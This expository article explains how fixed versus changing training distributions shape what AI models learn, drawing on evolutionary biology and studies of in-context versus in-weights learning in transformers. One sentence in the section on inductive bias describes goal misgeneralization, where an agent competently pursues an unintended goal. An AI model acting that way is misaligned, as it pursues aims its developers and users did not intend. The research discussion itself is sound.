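# How fixed and changing training distributions shape what AI models learn

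## What it means for training data to stay fixed or to change

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets those numbers from examples. A photo classifier starts with random parameters and receives thousands of labelled pictures. After each small batch, the training program adjusts the parameters to bring the model's answers slightly closer to the labels. Most theory of training assumes that the examples come from one unchanging source. Much real training breaks that assumption, because the source drifts or engineers deliberately change it. Two models can then be trained on the same examples in the same overall proportions and still learn different things, and the difference may show only in situations that were absent from both models' training.

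### Fixed and changing distributions

Write x for an input and y for the right answer. A loss function l(f(x), y) measures how bad the model f's prediction is for that pair. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), in *Dive into Deep Learning*, a textbook, describe training as the minimisation of the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the n examples at hand:

(1/n) Σ l(f(x_i), y_i)

People care about the risk, which is the expected loss over everything the source P(x, y) could produce. Nobody has data for the whole population, so people have to use the average loss over the sample instead.

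The substitution works well when the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every example comes from the same P(x, y). "Independent" means that one draw gives no information about the next, as with rolls of a die. Engineers approximate this by collecting a dataset and feeding it to the model in random order. A stationary distribution is one whose probabilities stay the same throughout training. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a cat detector that a company trains once, builds into a cat door and never updates.

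A training distribution that changes over time needs a time index, P_t(x, y). In *Prediction-Oriented Subsampling from Data Streams*, Mussati, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) call a data stream nonstationary when P_t(x, y) differs from one time to another. Since P_t(x, y) = P_t(y | x) P_t(x), either factor can change while the other stays fixed. Covariate shift is a change in P_t(x) alone. The inputs change but the right answer for each input doesn't, as when a classifier first trained on photographs of cats later gets cartoons of cats. Concept drift is a change in P_t(y | x), so the same input calls for a different answer than before, as when psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis. Mussati and colleagues also factor the distribution as P_t(x | y) P_t(y), which adds two cases. A disease can become more common while its symptoms stay the same, or its symptoms can change while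 its prevalence doesn't.

The distinction between covariate shift and concept drift determines whether one fixed function can always be correct. Under covariate shift, one can in principle, and the model only has to learn more of it. Under concept drift, no function of x alone can stay correct unless x contains information that indicates the time. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight while the pictures stay the same. No method that uses only the pictures could detect the change.

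*CaDrift* (2026), which presents a generator of artificial drifting data, distinguishes abrupt, gradual and incremental change. Abrupt change happens in a single step, gradual change includes a period when the old and new distributions coexist, and incremental change is slight at every step. Any of these may be recurrent, meaning that an earlier distribution returns. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that an environment that changes arbitrarily gives no consistent signal to learn from, so researchers usually assume either that the speed of change is limited or that long stable stretches are separated by jumps.

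### Where change comes from, and how fast

The most obvious reason training data changes is that the world changes. People buy Santa hats in December and then stop, but a recommender trained over the winter keeps offering them. Designers also change the data deliberately, either by using a curriculum, which orders the examples, commonly from easy to hard, or by training in successive stages with different data. *Temporal Task Diversity* (Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues, 2026) lists both methods alongside reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards. In reinforcement learning, the learner's own behaviour changes the data, since a better player reaches positions that a beginner never sees.

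Other agents can also change the data a learner sees. A car learning to drive in traffic faces a stationary problem if every other driver's habits stay fixed. Once the other drivers learn too, the same manoeuvre begins to have different consequences. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* calls change passive when it is independent of the learner's actions and active when it depends on them. Active change can reinforce itself. Zhang and colleagues describe a policing model that sends more patrols to neighbourhoods where it predicts high crime. The patrols discover more crime there, which is added to the training data and raises the model's next prediction.

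The data a model encounters can change on three timescales. The shortest is a single context, the text or record of interaction in the model's current input, during which its parameters stay fixed. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt within a context. If the reward rule switches halfway through an episode, the earlier part of the agent's record becomes misleading, but it becomes useful again if the old rule returns. On the middle timescale, the data change across training steps, and the parameters change in response. On the longest, the data change between training and release. A difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets later is called a distribution shift, and it can affect a model even if its training data were stationary. For example, the cat door would face a distribution shift if a new breed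 of cat appeared in the neighbourhood.

### A language model's training as a moving mixture

Large language models spend most of their training on one task, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge shuffled corpus. The training distribution is close to stationary during this phase but changes in later ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the whole sequence for a model with 375 billion parameters. Pretraining ran for 7.05 trillion tokens on one mixture and 8.05 trillion on a second, which had more web text and less source code. Mid-training used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected data, in four stages, as the context grew from 32,000 tokens to 512,000. The team then used reinforcement learning to train five separate specialists, merged them into one model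 and finished with a round of training on demonstrations.

The loss jumped at the first switch, from an average of 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps on the old mixture to 1.10 over the first 100 steps on the new one. It averaged 0.98 at the very end. The jump doesn't necessarily mean the switch damaged the model, because the new text may be harder to predict and the team also restarted the optimizer, which computes each update, at the same moment.

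Other developers follow a similar plan with different proportions. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion of mid-training and 50 or 100 billion of long documents, so the material that comes last is a few percent of the total. Switching data can also lower performance. Another language model, Solar Open 2, slipped in average performance on more than 50 benchmarks during the last pretraining stage, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes the drop to the shift in data. That is plausible, but the stage also lengthened the context, and the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

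Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, put all of this into one formula. At step t the model trains on a mixture

q_t = Σ_s λ_{s,t} · (source s at time t)

where the weights λ add up to one. They show that suitable forms of reinforcement learning fit here as well, because an update amounts to ordinary training on the current model's own successful answers. Conventional staged training is then the special case that puts all the weight on one source at a time. The formula separates two kinds of movement. Engineers change the weights, but in reinforcement learning the source itself changes with every update, since the model is what generates it.

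### Variety is not the same as change

A shuffled mixture of a hundred tasks is varied but stationary, while teaching the same tasks one after another makes the training distribution nonstationary, even though its long-run average is the same. Task diversity is the number of different tasks present at one time, and its effects are easy to confuse with those of a changing distribution.

*Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) makes the distinction precise for dated records. Putting the records in chronological order instead of shuffling them changes the local objective, which is the loss over the stretch of data that the model is currently training on. For any given parameters, the average loss over the whole dataset is the same in either order. For example, a person's employer can change over time. In a shuffled stretch, the same person appears with different employers in different years, so the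 year helps to predict the employer. In a chronological stretch, nearly every record has the same year, so attending to it helps the model very little.

An ideal learner, using exact Bayesian updating, would reach the same final beliefs whatever order the examples came in, as Mussati and colleagues note, because it multiplies a prior belief by the likelihood of each example. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues tested whether neural networks learn this way. If they did, a changing stream and a fixed one with the same long-run average should eventually produce the same model. The small networks in the study instead kept following the current tasks for hundreds of thousands of steps, so the researchers reject the Bayesian account. Gradient descent, the standard training method, uses only the current batch for each step and starts from the parameters left by the previous one. On a changing stream,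 this favours recent data, and one result is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data.

How much the order of training data matters varies. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took the data that its best curriculum-trained language models had seen, shuffled it and trained again. The resulting models beat the ordinary random baseline but did worse than the curriculum-trained ones, so part of the gain came from which data was selected and the rest from its order. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three curricula on Pythia, a family of open language models. The models went through the same sequence of learning phases under every ordering, and the differences in training stability shrank as the models grew. Both studies reordered a single corpus, and the effect can be larger when the sources are less alike.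 Song and colleagues found that a 124-million-parameter model kept its performance on general text when they mixed reasoning puzzles into the end of pretraining, but lost much of it when the puzzles came afterwards as a separate stage.

Shuffling doesn't completely remove the effects of order, either. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) found that even under random shuffling, the accidental order of the examples accounted for most of the size of the total update in each epoch (one pass through the data). These contributions cancelled out only over many epochs. They arise from chance rather than from a change in P_t, but they mean that the effect of shuffled data on the model is stationary only on average.

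### An alternating target

The smallest possible model shows how a learner can either average over change or chase it. The model is a single number w. At each step it receives a target m, and training moves w a tenth of the way there:

w ← 0.9w + 0.1m

The target is +1 for L steps, then −1 for L steps, and so on. Whatever L is, half the targets are +1 and half are −1, so the best constant answer under squared error is w = 0.

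During a +1 block the gap 1 − w shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step. After many blocks the motion settles into a regular swing, in which w enters a +1 block at −A and leaves it at +A. Hence 1 − A = 0.9^L (1 + A), which gives

A = (1 − 0.9^L) / (1 + 0.9^L)

| Block length L | w swings between | Average squared error | Squared error just after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.05 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
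| 10 | ±0.48 | 1.02 | 2.20 |
| 50 | ±0.99 | 0.42 | 3.96 |

(Both errors are taken before each update. Holding w at 0 gives an error of 1 at every step.)

With L = 1, the model stays near the average, much as it would on shuffled data. With L = 50, it follows the current target closely and does well overall, but at each switch it does about four times worse than a model that never moved. In the middle case, the model moves a lot but does no better than one that never moved. If training stops at the end of a +1 block of length 50, the released model has w = 0.99, and whether that is a good value depends on what comes next. Whether a change is fast or slow also depends on the learner's step size. With a much smaller step size, the model would average over blocks of 50 as well.

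Now suppose the model receives a cue c, which is +1 in the positive blocks and −1 in the negative ones, and predicts v·c. The best v is 1 in both kinds of block, so the gap between v and 1 keeps shrinking by a tenth at every step, even when the blocks switch. Once v reaches 1, the model predicts correctly in every block. The target still alternates, but its relation to the cue is fixed. More generally, *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* states that a decision problem whose rules change over time is equivalent to an unchanging problem with time as a hidden variable. A cue reveals that variable to the model.

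### Why the data leave a choice

Suppose a model has both parts, so that it predicts w + v·c, and both numbers start at zero before it trains on one long +1 block. Every pair with w + v = 1 fits those data perfectly. Because of the starting point and the update rule, gradient descent moves the two numbers equally and ends at w = v = 0.5, so the model predicts 0 at the first −1 step. If the training data also include some −1 examples, only w = 0, v = 1 fits. A shuffled mixture would rule out the other solutions just as well as a sequence, so in this case the model benefits from the variety in the data rather than from the change.

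Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues call a problem underspecified when the data do not identify a unique solution, as is often the case for large networks with billions of parameters. Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and training method to pick one solution among several that fit. Changing data may add a bias of its own. The same researchers hypothesize that training keeps reinforcing structure that predicts well at all times, while it must keep rebuilding structure that predicts well only at present. Their experiments can't distinguish this from a simpler hypothesis, that a changing stream just puts more distinct tasks within the network's recent memory.

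Inductive bias matters most outside the training distribution. Generalization within a distribution means low loss on fresh draws from the same P(x, y), which a held-out test set measures. Robustness means low loss on draws from a different distribution. Zhang and colleagues describe developers who added images from a game engine to the training data for a self-driving car's roadside detector. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had rendered every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned that texture.

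Statisticians can partly correct for covariate shift by weighting each training example by p(x)/q(x), its probability under the later distribution p divided by its probability under the training distribution q. This fails where q(x) is zero, because there are no training examples to weight. The model's predictions for those inputs depend entirely on its inductive bias. This is consistent with *Drift Happens* (2026), which argues that a model's robustness over time depends on both the size of the drift and how the model's built-in assumptions interact with it. Training data can also underspecify an agent's goals, just as it can underspecify a classifier's labels. This can lead to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though its training feedback was correct.

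## What evolutionary biology predicts for stable and changing environments

A model that faces an alternating target can settle on the average, track the current value or follow a cue. Organisms in a variable environment have similar options, and evolutionary biologists have worked out when each does best. In this analogy, a network's parameters correspond to the genotype, an organism's inherited genetic make-up, and the network's outputs correspond to the phenotype, the body and behaviour that develop from the genotype. Natural selection changes genotypes over many generations, but some organisms also adjust within their lifetime, much as a language model uses its context while its parameters stay fixed.

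### Specialists, generalists and bet-hedging

*Evolution in Changing Environments* (Levins, 1968) gave an early theory of how populations adapt to varying conditions. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (Donaldson Matasci, 2008) explains Levins's fitness set, which plots each possible phenotype by its fitness (the average number of surviving offspring per individual) in each environment. When the trade-off between two environments is weak, the edge of the set bulges outwards and a generalist does better than the average of the two specialists, but when the trade-off is strong, the edge curves inwards and the generalist does worse.

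Which type grows fastest also depends on whether individuals experience the variation separately or together. If individuals meet different conditions in the same year, good and bad luck average out within each generation, so the type with the highest arithmetic mean fitness grows fastest. If a drought hits the whole population at once, each type's fitnesses in successive years multiply, so the type with the highest geometric mean fitness grows fastest.

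Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely and affect every individual in the population. A wet-year specialist has fitness 2 in wet years and 0.5 in dry ones, while a generalist has 1.2 in both. A third genotype produces offspring of which half develop as wet-year specialists and half as dry-year specialists.

| Genotype | Wet year | Dry year | Arithmetic mean | Long-run growth factor per year |
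|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-year specialist | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | √(2 × 0.5) = 1 |
| Generalist | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Half of each specialist | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The specialist has a higher arithmetic mean growth rate than the generalist, but after five wet and five dry years its population is back to its starting size, while the generalist's has grown about sixfold. If wet and dry conditions varied between patches of ground instead of between years, the specialist would grow by a factor of 1.25 a year and outgrow the generalist.

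The third genotype is a bet-hedger, which gives up some success in good years to avoid disaster in bad ones. Many desert plants do this by producing seeds that germinate in different years, so that one drought can't kill them all. In the table, the bet-hedger beats the generalist because the trade-off is strong, but the order would reverse if the generalist's value were 1.3.

### When following a cue pays

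The generalist and the bet-hedger need no information about the coming year. Phenotypic plasticity, by contrast, is the capacity of one genotype to develop different traits in response to cues. (It is unrelated to loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn after long training on changing data.) *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) gives the water flea *Daphnia* as the classic example. When a water flea detects chemicals from a predator, it grows a helmet and a tail spine. A genetically identical flea in water without those chemicals saves energy by not growing the helmet and spine.

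Ku and colleagues draw the conditions for plasticity from work by Stephen Stearns, David Stephens and Thomas DeWitt. Selection generally favours plasticity when the environment fluctuates and reliable cues predict the changes. It works against plasticity when the environment is stable, when cues are unreliable or when plasticity's drawbacks are too great. In Stephens's models, learning helps most when conditions differ between generations but last long enough within a lifetime for experience to remain useful.

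Return to the wet and dry years, and give a plastic genotype one cue a year, which every member of the population receives. All of them develop the wet-year or the dry-year form accordingly. Their fitness is 2 if the cue is right and 0.5 if it is wrong. If the cue is right with probability p, the long-run growth factor is

2^p × 0.5^(1−p) = 2^(2p−1)

The growth factor with a shared cue exceeds the generalist's 1.2 once p is above about 0.63, and the bet-hedger's 1.25 once p is above about 0.66. These thresholds are well above one half because a wrong cue misleads the whole population at once. If each individual had its own independent cue, a fraction p would be right every year and the growth factor would be 0.5 + 1.5p. For p = 0.6, that gives 1.4, compared with 1.15 for the shared cue.

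A genotype can also combine the strategies by having only some of its offspring follow the cue. With a shared cue that is right 70% of the time, the growth factor is highest when about 83% of the offspring follow it and the rest do the opposite. Having all offspring follow the cue is optimal only when it is right at least 80% of the time.

These figures assume that plasticity itself does not reduce fitness. DeWitt and colleagues (1998) described several ways it can, including the upkeep of sensory and regulatory machinery and the effort of gathering information, as well as limits on plasticity, such as the delay between a cue and the finished trait. If the machinery reduces fitness by 10% every year, the cue has to be right about 71% of the time before the plastic genotype beats the generalist. In a permanently wet environment, the plastic type's fitness is 1.8 even with a perfect cue, compared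 with 2 for the specialist.

In simulated foragers, the learning rate that evolves depends on how often the environment changes. Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023), in *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*, simulated simple networks that predicted the value of food made of several ingredients. The ingredients' values switched at random between two sets. Each network adjusted its connections after receiving noisy feedback, and a genetic algorithm selected the learning rule. When switches were rare, low learning rates evolved. The rates rose as switches became more frequent, but then fell towards zero, because a network that stayed near the average of the two sets made smaller errors than one that kept adjusting to each switch. Noisier feedback also lowered the evolved rate. When the two sets were similar and the feedback was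 poor, the networks evolved to learn almost nothing during their lifetimes.

A plastic trait can become fixed if conditions stay the same for long enough. In the early 1950s the biologist Conrad Waddington exposed fruit-fly pupae to a heat shock, and some of them developed wings without the usual cross-veins. He bred only from the flies that showed this trait and repeated the treatment over many generations. Eventually some flies developed the trait without any heat shock, which Waddington called genetic assimilation. The heat had revealed which flies already carried gene variants that made the response easy, rather than causing the right mutations. Breeding from those flies accumulated the variants until the trait appeared without heat. Ku and colleagues compare this with a network that first relies on its context and later stores the answer in its parameters, and they test the comparison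 on transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

### Goals that change but share parts

So far the environment has alternated between known states, and the question has been how well a population copes with them. Changing environments could also alter what evolution builds, and so how well it handles states it has never met. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested this in 2005 by evolving logic circuits. Each circuit consisted of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. The goal was to compute a particular function of four inputs, for example

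(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is. In one condition the goal never changed. In the other, the AND became an OR and back again every 20 generations, while the two XOR parts stayed the same. Kashtan and Alon called this second scheme modularly varying goals.

The fixed goal typically produced compact circuits with no separable parts. The varying goals produced circuits with three modules, one for each XOR and one that a small rewiring could switch between AND and OR. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) shows an example of a compact circuit with 10 gates and a modular one with 11.

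The varying goals also made evolution faster. Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, counted the generations a random population needed to reach a given goal. They defined the speed-up as the number of generations under the fixed goal, T, divided by the number under varying goals. In the logic circuits, the speed-up grew roughly as T^0.7, with an uncertainty of 0.1 in the exponent, so a goal that took ten times as long under fixed conditions had about five times the speed-up.

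The 2009 model shows how this can happen. One part computes a·x₁ + b·x₂ from two inputs, with a small penalty, ε(a² + b²), on large weights. The first goal is to output 1 for the inputs (1, 1), so every pair with a + b = 1 works. Among these pairs, the penalty is smallest at a = b = 0.5, which mixes the two inputs. The second goal is to output 1 for (1, −1), which requires a − b = 1. Only a = 1, b = 0 satisfies both goals, and this solution is modular because the output depends on only one input.

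Under a constant goal, evolution quickly reaches the line of working solutions, then moves slowly along it towards the best one over a time of order 1/ε. When the goals alternate, each switch moves the weights from one line towards the other, and they soon reach the point where the lines cross. This modular solution is worse than the best one for either goal alone. If the goal stops changing, the weights drift back towards the best solution for that goal and the modularity disappears, again over a time of order 1/ε.

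In this model, switching very fast between the two goals is equivalent to selecting on their average, so the benefit again comes from variety and not from change. In a second version of the model, the goals have slightly different modular solutions. The weights first become modular and then move a short distance at every switch. They adapt well only if each goal lasts long enough for them to make that move, and the speed-up disappears if each goal lasts so long that they slowly return to the solution with the smallest weights.

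It is essential that the goals share structure. When Kashtan and colleagues alternated between randomly chosen goals in systems with three or more inputs, usually no set of weights came close to satisfying both. The weights circled the region where the two sets of solutions were closest and did badly at both goals. The earlier circuit simulations had the same problem, which the researchers call evolutionary confusion.

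### From remembering old goals to meeting new ones

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, asked whether a history of varying goals prepares a population for goals outside that history. They evolved logic circuits and RNA molecules; the goal for the RNA was to fold into a particular shape. After a few thousand generations of varying goals, populations often adapted to a familiar goal within a single generation, usually through one or two mutations. Populations evolved under a fixed goal took about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations. The populations with varying goals had evolved what the researchers call genetic triggers, positions in the genome where a single mutation turns one module into another.

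Parter and colleagues then mixed equal numbers of the two kinds of genome and gave them a new goal. When the goal was a new combination of familiar parts, descendants of the varying-goal genomes took over in about 68% of the RNA runs and 75% of the circuit runs. When one part was entirely new, they took over in about 70% of the circuit runs, but the RNA populations showed no significant difference. On randomly chosen circuit goals, both kinds were equally likely to win. Some pairs of goals shared no parts but had solutions only a few mutations apart. Populations exposed to these pairs evolved to switch quickly between them but adapted very poorly to anything new, so they showed memory without generalization, whereas a history of goals that shared parts led to both.

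Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, explain such results with the theory of machine learning. They simulated a network of genes that regulate one another and selected it for three body patterns in turn. The three came from a class of eight, all built from the same parts. The researchers then started the evolved network from random states to see which patterns it tended to produce. The outcome depended on how long each target lasted:

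- At 2 generations, the network produced a single pattern that combined the most common features of the three targets and matched none of them.
- At 40,000 generations, it produced all three targets and, less often, three members of the class that selection had never favoured.
- At 4 million generations, it produced only the first target.

No switching rate led the network to produce all eight patterns in the class. At a moderate rate, it fitted its past targets more and more closely, which eventually made it worse at producing the other patterns. This is overfitting, in which a learner captures peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones. Engineers often reduce overfitting by penalising complexity, so Kouvaris and colleagues penalised connections between genes. Penalising the number of connections led the network to produce all eight patterns, while penalising their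 strength, or adding random noise to the targets, helped only a little. The changing environment supplied the information in this experiment, but the network needed a suitable inductive bias to use it fully.

Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) went beyond hand-picked goals in *The variability of evolvability*, comparing fixed and alternating targets across 105 pairs, again with simulated gene networks. Alternation raised the best fitness that populations reached in some pairs and lowered it in others, with no general trend. Where it lowered the best fitness, evolving toward one target seemed to leave the population in a position from which it could not easily reach the other. Alternation consistently raised average fitness. It also made the networks more robust to mutations, the opposite of what Parter and colleagues found in their circuits and RNA.

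The populations also adapted in different ways. For a few pairs of targets, a single genotype produced both by responding differently to the starting states that came with them, which is phenotypic plasticity. Some of these networks also produced the correct pattern from new starting states. For other pairs, populations relied on new mutations after each switch, and some became faster at finding them. Petak and colleagues kept the switching period the same, so the timing of change can't explain these differences.

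Evidence from living organisms is less direct. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* reports that bacteria from more variable habitats tend to have more modular metabolic networks. But *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* suggests that modules could also evolve without goals that vary over time, because one genotype has to produce different patterns of gene activity in different parts of a body without new patterns disrupting old ones.

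A population can also evolve quickly after a change simply because it is new to the environment. The review *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* describes 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in a new environment. Their average fitness gain in the first 5,000 generations was ten times the gain between generations 15,000 and 20,000. Frequent change could keep a population in this early, rapid phase without improving its ability to generalize.

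### When a reliable cue starts to mislead

Plasticity and inherited preferences both depend on the relation between a cue and what it predicts. An evolutionary trap arises when rapid change breaks that relation and organisms keep responding as before, even though the response now harms them. Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz documented a well-known case in Western Australia in 1983. Males of the jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* look for large, shiny brown females with dimpled wing cases, but they were also trying to mate with discarded brown beer bottles, which had a dimpled band of glass near the base. The beetles had evolved without such bottles, so selection had not favored males that could tell them from females.

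A trap can quickly turn plasticity from an advantage into a disadvantage. In the growth formula, a plastic genotype with a shared cue that is right 90% of the time grows by a factor of 1.74 a year, compared with 1.2 for the generalist. If the environment changes so that the cue is right only 10% of the time, the plastic population's growth factor falls to 0.57, a 43% decline each year, while the generalist's stays at 1.2. The more reliable the cue was in the past, the more weakly selection favored keeping an alternative. A history of variable environments protects against this trap only if the cue sometimes failed in them.

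### Where the analogy with training is weak

The analogy between evolution and AI training is closest in the simplest models. In the 2009 model, the weights follow the fitness gradient, with the same penalty on large weights that engineers use, so the equations would also describe training a small linear network. Most of the other results come from populations of competing genotypes, which can contain several variants, some of which may already suit the next environment. Gradient descent normally adjusts a single set of parameters, so it can't keep a spare variant for later.

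Fitness multiplies across generations, while training usually minimises a sum or average of losses. If the numbers in the wet and dry example were averaged instead of multiplied, the specialist would beat the generalist, so the argument for generalists doesn't apply to every kind of training. It applies better to language models, because their standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct token, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. A single confident mistake therefore adds a lot to the loss, and spreading probability over several tokens resembles bet-hedging.

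Another difference is that an animal uses energy on senses and regulation that it may rarely need, whereas a transformer with a fixed design does about the same amount of computation whether or not it uses its context. Ku and colleagues suggest that a transformer may need almost no extra resources to maintain the ability to read cues, and that the difficulty of learning each strategy matters more. If so, a stable environment would put less pressure on a network than on an animal to stop reading cues.

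Populations and networks also retain the past differently. An organism's genes don't pass on what it learned in its lifetime, and selection changes the genome only through which organisms survive and reproduce. In gradient training, each batch directly changes the parameters that hold earlier learning, which is how catastrophic forgetting happens. Evolving populations can also lose old abilities. When Parter and colleagues stopped varying the goal and slightly favoured smaller circuits, the circuits lost their readiness to adapt to new goals within a few tens of generations.

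It is unclear which biological process training corresponds to. Miconi (2023), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, built a system with three nested loops. In the outer loop, evolution set a network's initial connections and how easily each could change. In the middle loop, the network changed its own connections to learn one task over a lifetime of 400 trials. In the inner loop, it held the current stimuli in its activity during each trial. After evolving on 14 tasks, the networks could learn another task they had not evolved on. A standard language model has only two loops, parameter updates and context. The updates take the place of both evolution and lifetime learning, although biological theory makes different predictions for each.

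## When a model stores answers and when it reads them from context

A transformer can get an answer from its parameters, also called weights, or from its current input. If a user asks for the capital of France, a language model can answer because training stored the fact in its parameters. This is in-weights learning. If the user pastes in a story about an invented country and asks for its capital, the model has to find the answer in the text. In-context learning means adapting to information in the current input without changing the parameters. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) gives a strict test for one form of it, which replaces the vector that represents a word with a random one, so that nothing the model has stored about the word can help, and checks whether the model still completes the task.

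A model can often get the same answer from its weights or from the prompt, as when a prompt repeats a fact that the model has already memorised. The training loss then can't show which source the model uses. The difference appears only when the prompt contradicts the weights, or when one of them lacks the answer.

### Which data bring out in-context learning

Chan, Santoro and colleagues showed in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) that whether in-context learning appears depends on properties of the training data. They used Omniglot, which contains 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence had eight labeled images followed by a query, a ninth image that the transformer had to label. Each character kept its label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the query's character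 appeared three times among the eight, so the model could either copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights. The other sequences contained random characters, so the context usually didn't help.

The researchers used two tests to distinguish the strategies. To measure in-context learning, they showed the model new characters labelled 0 or 1 at random, so it could find the answer only in the context. To measure in-weights learning, they used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the query's character out of the context.

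As the share of bursty sequences grew, the models became better at in-context learning and worse at in-weights learning. The same happened when the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 with rotated and mirrored copies. In-context learning also improved when the drawings of each character varied more, and when a character could have different labels in different sequences but kept the same label within each one. These changes all make labels harder to memorise, while copying from the context stays comparatively easy. Architecture also mattered, as recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time, never rose above chance on the in-context test, even with the same data and number of parameters.

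In most of these experiments, a model that was good at one strategy was poor at the other. Models learned both when some characters were much more common than others. The researchers gave the character of rank x a probability proportional to 1/x^a, a Zipfian distribution. With a = 1, the most common character appears ten times as often as the tenth most common. At this setting, the model stored the labels of the ten most common characters, never memorised the rare ones and could still learn new characters from the context. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow the same distribution, which may help explain why language models have both abilities.

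*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a theoretical model with an in-weights predictor, which uses stored answers, and an in-context predictor, which uses the context. For each input, the model uses the predictor with the lower expected error on new data. The in-weights predictor's avoidable error shrinks roughly as log(N)/N, where N is the number of training examples for that input. The in-context predictor can work without those examples, but irrelevant items in the context keep its error above a certain floor. It therefore works better for rare inputs, but the in-weights predictor can become more accurate once an input has appeared often enough. When the researchers made the inputs so noisy that memorised answers stayed unreliable, small transformers kept using the context even with the largest training sets.

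Burstiness affects only what appears together in one context, so the training distributions in these experiments did not change during training. In-context learning can therefore arise without such a change.

### How in-context learning can fade

In-context learning can also disappear under a stationary distribution. The 2022 experiments stopped after about 500,000 training steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, continued most of their runs for 50 million steps. Every training sequence was bursty, so the model could have solved all of them by copying from the context. In-context learning rose to a peak and then declined, while in-weights learning slowly increased. The training loss kept falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the decline.

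Adding layers did not stop in-context learning from declining. More characters made the decline more gradual, and a Zipfian distribution with a = 1 delayed it, but with a = 2 in-context learning never appeared. A penalty on large weights worked best, preserving in-context learning for as long as the researchers trained. But those models stored few labels, so the penalty didn't produce a model with both abilities.

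The researchers suspect that the cause is attention, the operation a transformer uses to pick out relevant parts of its input. Attention never matches a query to the context perfectly, so memorised labels may eventually give a slightly lower loss. A later experiment in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) supports this. The relevant image in the context had previously been any drawing of the same character as the query, but in this experiment it was identical to the query. In-context learning then persisted in a two-layer transformer. It also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer one, but this evidence is weaker because in-context learning fades very slowly in the larger model.

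The same study found that a hybrid strategy replaces in-context learning. When a prompt showed two familiar characters with their labels swapped, the network followed the swapped labels early in training. Late in training, it gave the query the label from training, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt. Otherwise, its accuracy was barely above chance. Singh and colleagues (2025) traced the switch to the network's first layer. Early on, this layer passed information from each image to the label after it, but later each label attended mainly to itself. The second layer, which picks a label and copies it to the output, hardly changed.

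This shared second layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears even though it doesn't last. When the researchers trained the network on data that only in-context learning could solve, it made almost no progress for a long time. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that had already learned the hybrid strategy.

There is less evidence from large language models. Chan, Chen and colleagues trained Gemini Nano 1, a model with 1.8 billion parameters, to memorise where eight people live. They then stated in the prompt that one of these people lived in an invented city. The original model always answered with the invented city, but the retrained model sometimes gave the memorised one. This shows that stored answers can override the context, but the experiment used only eight deliberately memorised facts and does not show whether in-context learning fades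 in ordinary pretraining. Singh and colleagues (2023) suggest that the many rare words in natural language may delay any such decline.

### Varying stability and cue reliability separately

This fading resembles genetic assimilation, so Ku and colleagues tested whether the conditions that favour plasticity in organisms also favour in-context learning in transformers. They changed the training distribution over time, and varied how long a task lasts across training steps and how reliably the prompt identifies it.

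In their first task, the model predicts points on a sine curve, f_t(x) = A_t sin(x + φ_t). The prompt contains ten points from the curve, followed by a new x. The amplitude and phase, θ_t = (A_t, φ_t), drift from one training step to the next according to

θ_t = αθ_(t−1) + (1−α)θ̃_t

where θ̃_t is a fresh random draw, with an amplitude between 0.5 and 1.5 and a phase between 0 and 2π. With α = 0 there is a new curve at every step, and with α = 1 the curve never changes. Adding random noise to the ten points makes the cues less reliable.

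The second task uses Omniglot. Each of the 1,623 characters has a label, 0 or 1. From one step to the next, the label stays the same with probability γ and otherwise switches, so its stability is α = 2γ − 1. The prompt contains two labelled images, one of which shows the same character as the query. Each label in the prompt is correct with probability ρ.

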